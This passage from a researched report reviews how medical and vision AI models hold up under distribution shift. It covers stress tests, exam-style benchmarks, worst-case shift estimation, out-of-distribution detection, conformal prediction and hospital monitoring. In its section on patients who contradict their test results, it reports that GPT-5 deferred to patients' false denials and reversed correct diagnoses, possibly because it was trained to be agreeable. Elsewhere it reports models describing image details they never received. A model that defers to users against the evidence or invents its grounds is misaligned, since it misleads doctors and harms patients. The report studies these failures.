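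Large networks showed a similar pattern. The researchers compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none exceeded 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet. In another test, the researchers tinted the images so that the colour matched the class in training but not in testing. Pretraining gave almost no protection against this shortcut, but it helped when the test images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down.

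The ImageNetV2 result seems to conflict with CLIP's success on the same test set, probably because the original CLIP had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues cite evidence that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a robust model on its own X-rays may therefore teach it to rely on shortcuts in those images.

The fine-tuning dataset can be small, so balancing it by hand may be practical. In a hair-colour task, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on 64 examples chosen to remove a misleading correlation. It was more robust than a model fine-tuned on all of CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. The model already had general visual knowledge from pretraining, and it didn't learn the shortcut from the small dataset.

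### Medical questions with missing or misleading images

Language models can answer medical questions without any fine-tuning by a hospital, but they may have learned shortcuts from their original training data. Researchers look for these shortcuts with stress tests, in which they alter chosen parts of the input and check whether the output responds as it should.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 on multiple-choice questions with medical images. When they removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. Many of the *JAMA* questions can evidently be answered from the text alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read images.

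The researchers then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would score 20%. GPT-5's results were:

| Change to the answer options | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| New order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with unrelated ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5 seems to have relied on which options tend to appear together, since it did no better than guessing when the options were unrelated. It may also have memorised some of the questions, many of which are online. But this doesn't show that it uses the same cues when it has the image. A student who has to choose an option would also make an educated guess. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer, which is the safer response in a clinic.

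The evidence that order matters is also weak. The fall from 37.7% to 32.0% amounts to ten questions, and GPT-5 did slightly better after the reordering when it was given the image.

In the most informative test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. If GPT-5 had ignored the image, it would have kept its old answers and scored at most about 17%, so it clearly used the image in many cases, but in many others it failed to give the new correct answer. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

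Some of the models' explanations for correct answers described details in an image that the model had not received. Other explanations gave confident, medically plausible reasoning for wrong answers. A doctor therefore can't rely on a convincing explanation to show that the model used the right evidence.

### When patients contradict their test results

Exam questions are much tidier than what patients tell their doctors. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek, Qwen3-Max and three smaller Qwen3 models on 240 cases, each written in a clean version and a harder one. Each harder version added irrelevant detail, emotional language, a contradiction or another complication. On the clean cases, all seven models extracted between 92.5% and 95% of the relevant facts, and five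 ranked the urgency of 39 out of 40 cases correctly.

The models diverged most clearly when patients contradicted objective findings. In one case, GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis of alcoholic liver disease when the patient firmly denied drinking, even though laboratory results pointed to it. Across such cases, GPT-5 reversed 27% of the judgements it had got right in the clean version, compared with 15% for Qwen3-Max, 10% for Gemini 3 Pro and 6% for DeepSeek. The difference between GPT-5 and DeepSeek comes from only 40 cases. Shen and colleagues suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it defer to patients, but they didn't test this.

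Medical fine-tuning made the smallest Qwen3 model less stable. The model reversed 27% of its correct judgements before fine-tuning and 50% afterwards. This fits the warning about fine-tuning that was based on image models, but one fine-tuned model isn't enough to show how common the problem is.

A low reversal rate is also worth little if the model performs the task badly, as with the program that answers "benign" for every patient. A compressed Qwen3 model reversed only 5% of its judgements but was poor at extracting the relevant facts from noisy accounts.

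The most dramatic result that Shen and colleagues report, a nearly eightfold variation in performance on noisy accounts (from 0.64 to 4.98), needs more caution. The index combines how many relevant facts a model extracts with how little else it writes, so a wordy model can score badly without missing many facts. The models also differed on clean cases, where the compressed model scored 2.67 and GPT-5 about 5.1, so noise widened an existing gap.

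Deliberate attacks cause far more errors than these fixed changes. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) let automated attackers alter exam questions for up to five rounds, choosing each change based on the model's previous answers. The attackers overturned most of the initially correct answers. This test is closer to one of adversarial robustness than of robustness to ordinary shifts, because patients don't search for wording that makes a model fail.

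These studies show that a model with high exam scores can still be unstable, but their exact error rates don't describe newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) covers those newer models, though not on medical tasks. It gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in names, order or layout, and may have different right answers.

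The researchers asked every question six times and used the results to calculate the chance that a model would be right in all of 16 attempts, four at each question in a family. This standard is strict, since a single wrong answer in a family's 24 attempts lowers its score to one third. Only five of the 15 ways to pick four attempts at the missed question avoid the error.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 attempts |
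|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The five best models overall, listed first in the table, average 86% on the strict measure. Claude Fable 5.2 loses about three points to refusals and to answers cut off by a length limit.

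Some decline is unavoidable when a model has to be right 16 times. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it tended to get a given question either always right or always wrong. Its chance of at least one correct answer in four tries was 97.9%, and its chance of four correct answers was 97.5%. Asking this model the same question again would therefore catch very few of its errors. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always failed and half from answers that varied between tries.

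Changing the question is more revealing. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four. In one spatial reasoning family, the 18 models together failed 78 of 108 attempts at one version and only 11 of 324 attempts at the other three. That version may simply be harder, since 15 of the models had trouble with it. Even so, a developer who tested only the other three would have overestimated the models' reliability.

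About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. More reasoning helped much less with these errors than with mathematical ones. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Another 8% of wrong answers came from shortcuts in the ordinary sense, where models solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of using the detail that had changed.

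These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several older models had failed and gave the models no tools. They also didn't measure whether people would be right 16 times in a row. People answered the first question of each family correctly 90.8% of the time on a single try.

The exam can't show whether a model would stay accurate with a new scanner or a different group of patients. Its main lesson for high-stakes use is that a hospital that tests a model by asking each question once, in one form, may miss failures that repeated tries and small changes would expose. If a model must read several images correctly before a treatment decision, even a small error rate per image can add up to a larger chance of at least one error.

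### Can a model understand causes and still be unstable?

A language model might correctly explain that doctors insert a chest tube after diagnosing a collapsed lung, and still use the tube as a cue when it reads an X-ray. Conversely, the rule that uses only the clinical sign is stable, although it can't answer causal questions. Correct answers to causal questions therefore don't provide the evidence a safety case needs about the model's own inferences. The theorems about general agents don't provide that evidence either, because they apply only to agents that already do well under a very wide range of shifts or goals.

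*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested both abilities on 150 medical exam questions, using six mostly small or older models, including GPT-4o mini, MedGemma 27B and MiniMax M2.5. The test of causal understanding required each model to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different option correct. In one successful example, MedGemma changed a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct heparin dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units.

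Only 228 of 900 attempts to change a question's answer (25.3%) succeeded. MedGemma answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly and produced valid changes for 63.3%. For a DeepSeek model, the figures were 81.6% and 10.0%. Knowing the right answer is therefore much easier than knowing what would change it. But the researchers chose the first option that differed from the model's answer as the target, and it may be impossible to reach some of those targets with a small change. GPT-4o mini, one of the tested models, made 837 of the 900 judgements about whether a change was realistic, including many about its own attempts. MedGemma made the rest, and no clinician checked the judgements.

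To test stability, the researchers added a short description of the patient's race and sex to each question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). This rate can't be read as a measure of bias, because the descriptions sometimes contradicted the case. In one question, the added description was of a 45-year-old white male, but the patient in the case was a 25-year-old woman. The models also chose their answers partly at random, so some answers would have changed without any description.

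The models' ability to produce valid changes didn't closely match the stability of their answers. MiniMax M2.5 produced valid changes more than twice as often as the DeepSeek model, but its answers were no more stable (a change rate of 31.3% versus 30.0%). This comparison is only suggestive, because the paper's rates for individual models average 36%, which doesn't fit the overall 20.3%.

### Training a model to undo its own changes

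In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose double counterfactual consistency, a way to test and improve causal reasoning without an answer key. Suppose a model answers 12 when asked how many pens are in three boxes of four. It then changes the question, perhaps to boxes of five, and answers 15. Finally, it reverses the change and answers the restored question. The model is consistent if its first and third answers match.

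Consistency can serve as a score, as a filter that rejects inconsistent attempts, or as a reward in further training. With the filter, models needed about four attempts on average to reach agreement. Lin and colleagues tried these uses on six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On school mathematics problems with an added condition or irrelevant detail, the filter and the reward generally raised accuracy, although the worked examples in the prompt hurt the Qwen models on problems with irrelevant detail. On altered programming questions, only the Llama models benefited. Accuracy on the original mathematics problems improved little or not at all.

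The method doesn't check the middle answer, so a model that answers 12 all three times counts as consistent even though it ignored the change. A model can also learn to copy its first answer. Lin and colleagues saw this kind of shortcut when they trained one model for longer than usual, and they recommend stopping training early or hiding the first answer from the last step. The method also tests only changes that the model itself invents, which may not include the ones that matter in a hospital.

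### Recovering from a bad reasoning step

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so an early mistake could lead to errors in everything that follows. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this on nine open models. They interrupted correct reasoning at five points and altered it in one of seven ways, for example by adding a false mathematical fact, a wrong step or an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued from the altered text eight times and counted as robust on a problem if at least five of its final answers were right.

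Most models recovered almost every time, and larger ones generally did better. The models often wrote something like "Wait" just after the alteration and then corrected the mistake. However, the Wikipedia paragraph made the remaining reasoning at least 50% longer in every model, and several times longer in some.

Rewording the earlier reasoning without changing its meaning reduced accuracy most consistently. The rewording removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. The share of their sentences that expressed doubt fell from about 15% to about 8%. Adding the word "Wait" after an alteration improved recovery in many cases, which supports the idea that doubt helps models recover.

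This is good evidence that these models can correct errors in their own working, at least on problems they can already solve. The researchers used only mathematics, science and logic problems that every model had already answered correctly. The original question remains intact in such problems, so a model can check a suspicious step against it. A misleading scanner marker or a patient's false denial, however, is part of the question itself, so to handle it correctly the model has to distinguish the reliable parts of its input from the unreliable ones.

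## How can robustness be tested before and during use?

Tests before deployment differ in how many changes they cover and how much the tester has to assume. The wider the guarantee, the stronger the assumptions tend to be:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Accuracy at the sites tested | The next site resembles one of them |
| Stress tests on edited inputs | The response to each edit | The edits are realistic and cover the factors that matter |
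| Worst-case estimate from one dataset | Average error under the worst shift of a chosen kind | Everything else stays the same, and the data contain every relevant kind of case |
| Verified bounds | A proved limit on error under a whole set of interventions | The causal model is correct |

### External validation and stress tests

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports that when models trained at one hospital were tested at another, their AUC was sometimes slightly better but more often significantly worse. The changes were similar for logistic regression and a neural network, so they depended more on the pair of hospitals than on the type of model. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) write in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* that external tests support only limited conclusions if nobody can fully describe how the datasets differ.

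A developer with only one dataset can sometimes use a natural experiment to test robustness. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) suggests using the weekend effect, since hospitals work differently at weekends. The developer could train a model on weekday admissions and test it on weekend ones.

Stress tests, like edited training data, cover only the features that someone thought to edit. Even if 1,000 swaps of a scanner marker change no diagnoses, the model may still rely on an untested feature, such as image sharpness.

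Researchers often find such factors by luck. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe language models that were supposed to judge whether one sentence followed from another. Some could answer correctly after seeing only one of the two. Automated searches help, but according to *SPELUNKA* (2026), they mostly look for subsets of data on which a model performs badly at a defined task. They will therefore miss a shortcut that works on all the available data.

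Lee and colleagues argue that examining a network's internal workings could reveal shortcuts that nobody had guessed, but they report that current methods are unreliable. Altering the same internal feature can have different effects on similar inputs, and several features can appear to explain the same behaviour. For now, these methods are more useful for suggesting stress tests than for replacing them.

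### Finding the worst shift within one dataset

Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate how badly a model could do under a chosen kind of shift, without data from a second site. The tester names the variables whose distribution stays fixed (Z), such as age and disease, and the variables that may shift given those (W), such as whether doctors order a blood test. The tester also chooses a proportion p of the sample. The procedure then has three steps:

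1. Estimate the model's average loss for each combination of Z and W.
2. Among patients with the same Z, select the share p with the highest estimated loss, using only W to choose between them.
3. Average the loss over the selected patients, with a correction for errors in the first step.

Because the selection takes the same share from every Z, the mix of ages and diseases stays the same. In symbols, the worst-case risk is

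max E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] / p, where E[h(W, Z) | Z] = p.

Here μ is the average loss and h, between 0 and 1, is the share of each group that the procedure selects.

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 patients, and the tester fixes disease status, lets test orders shift and sets p to 50%:

| Patients | Number | Model's error | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, tested | 400 | 5% | 150 |
| Ill, not tested | 100 | 40% | 100 |
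| Healthy, tested | 100 | 30% | 100 |
| Healthy, not tested | 400 | 5% | 150 |

The error rate is 11% overall and 17% in the selected half. That half resembles a hospital where doctors test 60% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, instead of 80% and 20%. Setting p to 50% covers every policy that at most doubles how often doctors test, or don't test, any kind of patient. When p is 20%, the selection contains only untested ill patients and tested healthy ones, and the error rate is 35%. No sensible hospital would test only its healthy patients, so choosing p requires judging which policies are plausible.

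Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a sepsis model trained on records from a dataset of 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital. They held back 10,000 patients for the evaluation and let orders for a laboratory test shift while keeping demographics and disease status fixed. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. Among subsamples with a 23% ordering rate, the one on which the model performed worst contained 39% of the evaluation patients. The model's estimated accuracy on that subsample roughly matched its real accuracy at the second hospital.

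The analysis also showed that accuracy fell as test orders became less closely related to sepsis. The model would therefore do worse in hospitals where doctors test widely instead of selectively, which makes them poor places to deploy it. A second model, trained to withstand changes in test ordering, did significantly better only on the worst subsamples that made up 10% or less of the data.

This is encouraging, but it is one comparison within one health network. Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never predicted it would be 97.9% accurate. The method works with other losses, so a tester can penalise missed cases more heavily. The loss should also reflect how the predictions will be used. *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (2024) finds that measures such as accuracy can understate the worst outcome when a model's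 predictions are used to decide who receives a scarce resource.

The data also limit what the test can show. Emergency department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where different things happen to patients. Testing small values of p requires a large dataset. The result describes a real change in policy only if Z includes the confounders of the relationship between test orders and whatever those orders affect.

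A related method, from *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024), starts from the required performance instead of p and estimates a size above which every subgroup meets it.

### Why did performance fall?

Once a model has done worse somewhere, developers need to know whether the inputs changed or the relation between inputs and outcome did. Suppose a model's error rate is 8% at an old hospital and 20% at a new one:

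| Age | Share of patients, old / new | Error rate, old / new |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% / 40% | 5% / 5% |
| 65 and over | 20% / 60% | 20% / 30% |

If we change the age mix first and keep the old error rates, the overall error rises to 14%, and the changed relation accounts for the other 6 points. But if we change the error rates first, the changed relation accounts for only 2 points and the age mix for 10.

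*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) avoids choosing an order by comparing error rates on a shared population that gives most weight to inputs common in both places. The density of this population is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the two original densities. In the example, 64% of the shared population is under 65, and the changed relation accounts for 3.6 points. All three answers are for the same two hospitals, so the exact split is partly a matter of convention.

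The method trains a classifier to predict which place each record came from, then gives the most weight to the records that are hardest to classify. It also needs some outcome data from the new place.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict employment from census data. One model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They used the method to attribute much of the loss to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. Adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

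Another model was trained only on people aged up to 25, and the method correctly identified unfamiliar inputs as the cause of its errors. New data on all ages raised its accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

An average loss in accuracy can hide a much larger loss in one subgroup. Singh, Xia and colleagues (*Who experiences large model decay and why?*, 2025) therefore test whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost too much accuracy, then look for variables that could explain the loss. They moved a model that predicts readmission from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients.

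Their method pointed to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently. After the researchers corrected this data error, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup the test could find. This is a practical success, but the method keeps any explanation that the data can't rule out, so many wrong explanations will remain when there are few patients.

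Neither method identifies which of the many possible mechanisms caused a relation to change. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which covers credit-risk models, first tests for changes in composition and inputs, then attributes the rest of the deterioration to the model itself. That remainder also includes any effects of composition or inputs that the first two tests missed.

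### Proving a limit on the error

Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, calculate limits that hold for every intervention in a set. They start with a causal Bayesian network, a causal graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The tester lists the variables whose tables may change. In some versions, the arrows into those variables may change too.

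The probability of an error is a sum over all combinations of the variables. A program turns this sum, together with the decision rule, into a circuit of additions and multiplications. To get an upper bound, the program takes the largest term instead of the sum wherever the calculation branches on a changeable variable, as if an opponent chose that variable's value. The bound can be too high because the opponent may use information that the real mechanism wouldn't have.

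A second algorithm finds the lower bound by starting with one intervention and changing one part of the tables at a time until no such change raises the error. The true worst case lies between the two bounds.

In one example, an insurer uses a rule to predict whether a claim's medical cost will be high, based on the customer's age, driving history and car model. In the original network, the rule misses a high cost for 2.5% of customers. If customers can alter their driving history, the upper bound on this share is 7.2%, at which point the rule misses every high-cost customer. The bound revealed a flaw in the rule, which predicts a low cost for anyone whose driving history is "None". If customers can also change their car model and its cushioning, the bound is 13.9%.

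The calculation is fast for problems of this size. One set of changes to six variables in the insurance network contained about 10³⁶ interventions, and the method bounded the worst rate of missed high-cost customers between 32.8% and 34.3%. In the larger hepar2 network, with a 12-input rule, the bounds agreed to four decimal places, and building the circuit took 73 seconds. But the largest rule tested had 16 inputs, and the method needs discrete variables, so it is far from handling a neural network that reads X-rays.

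The guarantee holds only if the graph correctly shows which relations can change. In the scanner example, if the tester allows for any change in the marker's relation to the disease, the rule that follows the clinical sign has a proved worst-case error of 20%. But if a new scanner blurs the sign so that it agrees with the disease only 60% of the time, the real error is 40%. The proof is valid, but the tester wrongly assumed that the sign would stay as clear as before.

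### Can a detector recognise unfamiliar cases?

After deployment, a hospital can screen each case with an out-of-distribution detector. Most detectors use either the model's uncertainty or the distance between the model's internal features for the case and those for the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures whether a case came from a different distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be confident that an aeroplane is a dog, yet uncertain about an ordinary photograph of both animals.

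One study tested 14 image models with uncertainty-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images that it should have classified correctly. Detection and robustness conflict because a robust model should give the same prediction when a harmless detail changes, so its prediction can't also signal the change.

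Spurious features make out-of-distribution inputs harder to detect. For *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks on Waterbirds with 70% of each kind of bird on its usual background. At the same 95% setting, a detector wrongly accepted 74% of landscapes without birds and 37% of unrelated images such as house numbers. The networks classified 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds.

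Medical results from 2026 are no better. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used CT scans of 2,366 people with head and neck cancer to train models that predict survival and recurrence. They then tested each model on scans taken with different settings from the training scans, such as a longer exposure. The C-index fell in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.299. Each test group had only 100 patients, so the individual figures are imprecise.

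Nine standard detectors had average AUCs between 0.41 and 0.55 for distinguishing the shifted scans from the familiar ones, where random guessing gives 0.5. A detector designed for survival models reached 0.56 to 0.59. Even for this detector, the correlation between how well it detected a shift and how much the shift harmed predictions was only 0.26.

Newer methods are designed to detect harm directly. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests one such method on 14 datasets with pretrained models for tabular data. In controlled tests, the method's signal grew with the severity of harmful shifts and stayed near chance for small harmless ones, but large harmless shifts still caused false alarms.

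A simpler check may work better for known changes. Zhao and colleagues sorted their scans by the settings recorded in the image files, and a hospital can use the same records to block scans from an untested machine.

### Abstention and conformal prediction

A model can also abstain, leaving a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. As explained earlier, this doesn't help if the model follows only the scanner marker. A model that weighs the sign and the marker as the training hospital's data suggest is 97% confident when they agree and 69% confident when they conflict. If it abstains below 90%, the results per 1,000 patients are:

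| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Cases left to doctors | 260 | 740 |
| Cases the model keeps | 740 | 260 |
| Errors among the cases it keeps | 20 (3%) | 180 (69%) |

Doctors now see most of the patients the model would have got wrong, but the model's confident answers are wrong more than half the time. The most useful warning is that the share of patients on whom it abstains has nearly tripled.

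Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The developer runs the model on labelled calibration cases and scores each as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. The developer then chooses a cut-off so that at least 95% of these scores are at or below it, with a small adjustment for sample size. For a new patient, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off. The guarantee holds on average if the new patients come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

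In the scanner example, the set contains one answer when the sign and marker agree and both answers when they conflict. It includes the truth for 98% of patients in the training hospital and 82% in the new one. Even 82% overstates the method's reliability, because a set with both answers can't be wrong. In the new hospital, single answers are wrong 69% of the time, as in the table above.

A safety margin can absorb some shifts in data. *CARE* (2026) describes a conformal safety layer that limits omissions in medical summaries. Its developers set cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to others, with a 15% limit on omissions. Omissions stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 transfers and were 15.5% in the other. The cut-offs were cautious, which left room for the shift. The formal guarantee did not apply to these transfers, and the paper recommends recalibrating for each new setting.

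### Monitoring and retraining

Monitoring covers many cases, so it can reveal shifts that no single case shows. Every combination of sign and marker in the new hospital also occurs in the training hospital, but the share of patients whose sign and marker conflict rises from 26% to 74%. Staff could notice this rise within days, before they know any diagnoses.

A change in the inputs doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) includes three tasks whose inputs shifted by the same amount, by the paper's measure. Accuracy fell by 8.7 points in one and rose by 13.1 and 63.4 points in the others. A new definition of a disease can also lower accuracy while the inputs stay the same.

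Measuring accuracy requires outcomes, which may arrive late and in small numbers. Suppose a hospital sees 20 collapsed lungs a month, its model normally misses 10% of them, and staff investigate any month with six or more misses. Chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 1% of months. If the miss rate doubles to 20%, staff will investigate in only about 20% of months, and if it triples, in about 58%. Pooling several months makes the check more sensitive but delays the response.

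The outcomes can also mislead. If doctors order a confirming test only for patients the model flags, they will never discover many of its misses. Testing a random sample of the other patients would reveal some of them. A correct warning may also look like a false alarm because it led doctors to prevent the event it predicted.

Retraining after an alarm can create new problems. Singh and colleagues updated a model of health insurance coverage after moving it from Nebraska to Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the overall AUC from 0.69 to 0.73, but in one subgroup the new model's AUC was only 0.42. An update limited to the affected subgroup and variables had an AUC of 0.75 overall and 0.66 in that subgroup. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only modest evidence that the targeted update is better.

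*TRACE* (2026) describes a way to check a retrained model before it replaces the old one. The method calculates an upper limit on how much the error on the original data can change, based partly on how far the inputs have shifted and how much the two models' outputs differ. Its score identified risky replacements well in synthetic and image tests. The theory assumes that only the inputs have shifted, so it doesn't cover a new definition of the disease.

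### A test plan for one clinical model

In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to flag chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist reads them first. Radiologists still read every image, so the hospital soon learns about most of the model's mistakes. The model normally finds 90% of collapsed lungs. The hospital tolerates a drop of five percentage points, so the model must find at least 85% under each change below, with false alarms for at most 10% of patients without a collapsed lung.

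| Change | Test before use | Fallback if the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Patients don't have a chest tube yet | Score untreated patients separately; add and erase tubes in copies of images | Do not deploy the model |
| Another scanner or new settings | Test labelled images from each machine and setting | Block those images, using the file records |
| More portable scans of very ill patients | Estimate the worst shift with diagnosis and age fixed | Leave portable scans out of the model's queue |
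| Collapsed lungs become rarer | Recalculate false alarms per true case | Raise the threshold if the model still finds 85%; otherwise stop using it |
| New model or image-processing software | Repeat every test on stored images | Keep the old version |

The hospital applies the 85% minimum to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. If the model finds 182 of 200 collapsed lungs in untreated patients, the interval runs from about 86% to 94% and the model passes. If it finds 46 of 50, its score is slightly higher, but the interval starts at 81% and the hospital needs more cases.

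Suppose the model finds 82% of collapsed lungs on portable scans and 92% on other scans. Portable scans could triple from 20% of cases to 60%, so the tester sets p to one third. The model would then find 86% overall. This average is above the minimum, but the model would still find only 82% in the sickest patients, who get portable scans. The hospital therefore applies the minimum to portable scans separately and leaves them out.

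Once the model is in use, software checks that each file came from an approved scanner and setting. Staff review the share of marked images every week and the missed cases every month, using the six-miss alarm described above. They also pool the misses each quarter to catch smaller declines. If the share of marked images moves outside its agreed range or an alarm sounds, they switch the marking off, and radiologists go back to reading images in the order they used before the model. The hospital restarts the model only after staff have found the cause and repeated the tests.

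Blocked images need separate handling because a radiologist who is used to the marks may assume that an unmarked image is probably normal and leave it until last. The hospital sends portable scans straight to the front of the queue and labels other blocked images "not assessed".
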